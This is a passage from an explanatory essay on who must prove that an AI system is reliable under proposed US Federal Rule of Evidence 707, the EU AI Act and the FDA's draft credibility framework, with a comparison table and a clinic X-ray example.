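Lawmakers face the same questions about who must show that a system is reliable, and how convincingly. In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence already requires an expert witness who relies on an AI tool to show that her methods are reliable. The rule doesn't cover witnesses who aren't experts. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) gives the law professor Jeffrey Bellin's example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was guilty, testimony that no rule squarely forbids.

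Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* describes one example the drafters had in mind, an AI report offered in a malpractice case that concludes a physician missed a diagnosis. If a patient sued the clinic and offered the model's flag as proof that her doctor overlooked a fracture, she, not the clinic, would have to show that the model is reliable.

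The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) revised its draft rule in May. Under the revision, a party offering an AI output without an expert witness at trial would have to notify the other side and establish that the output helps the judge or jury, rests on sufficient data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. The party would ordinarily need an expert to explain to the court how the system produced the output, but in exceptional circumstances the court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

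According to the committee's explanatory note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should also usually find that the party hasn't shown the system to be reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert describe how the system was trained and by showing, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. The note also directs courts to consider whether the system has been validated in circumstances similar enough to the case, and whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated it. Ana needs to know similar things about Carla's test.

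Lawyers also disagree about whether a model is more like a speaker or an instrument. The first draft of the rule exempted simple instruments such as thermometers and scales. Bellin's article proposes a "hearsay solution", and hearsay rules cover what speakers said out of court. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules thinks hearsay law probably doesn't apply, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a model. The Committee compares AI output with expert testimony instead, and suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. That seems wise given how the students behaved with GPT-4.5, though a warning doesn't give jurors feedback.

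None of this is law. The committee decided in May not to put the revised rule out for comment, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that experts at an October hearing struggled to separate "AI-generated" conclusions from the ordinary use of software. By November, officials were moving towards shelving the project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

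The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility between the company that provides a system and the organisation that deploys it. Article 15 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it for an appropriate level of accuracy and to declare that level in the instructions. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it performs. A deployer that controls the input data must also make sure the data are relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose. These duties don't yet apply to medical devices.

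In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance with a framework for the credibility of AI models that companies use to support claims about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The guidance wouldn't cover the clinic's X-ray model, but its framework comes closest to the calculation about sending patients home. A company first states what question the model will help to answer and what role the model will play. It then assesses the risk, which depends on how much the decision rests on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. The higher the risk, the more evidence the company needs.

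| Rule | Who must show reliability | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed Rule 707 | The party that offers the output as evidence | The judge | Before the output counts as evidence at trial |
| EU AI Act, Articles 15 and 26 | The provider, while the deployer monitors | Regulators and assessors, and deployers through the declared accuracy | Before sale, and then during use |
| FDA draft framework | The company that uses the model to support claims about a drug | The FDA | Before the FDA relies on the results |

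These rules put the burden of proof on whoever sells the system or wants others to accept its output, so none of them would require Ana to prove anything herself. The EU adds a duty to keep monitoring the system. Rule 707 would apply the same standard in every case, requiring that the output more likely than not come from a reliable method, while the FDA's standard rises with the stakes. A clinic in Europe could meet its duties as a deployer and still not know whether to send a cleared patient home. Even if the provider declared 95% accuracy, the director would still need to find out whether the model misses more than 7.6% of the fractures among her own patients.
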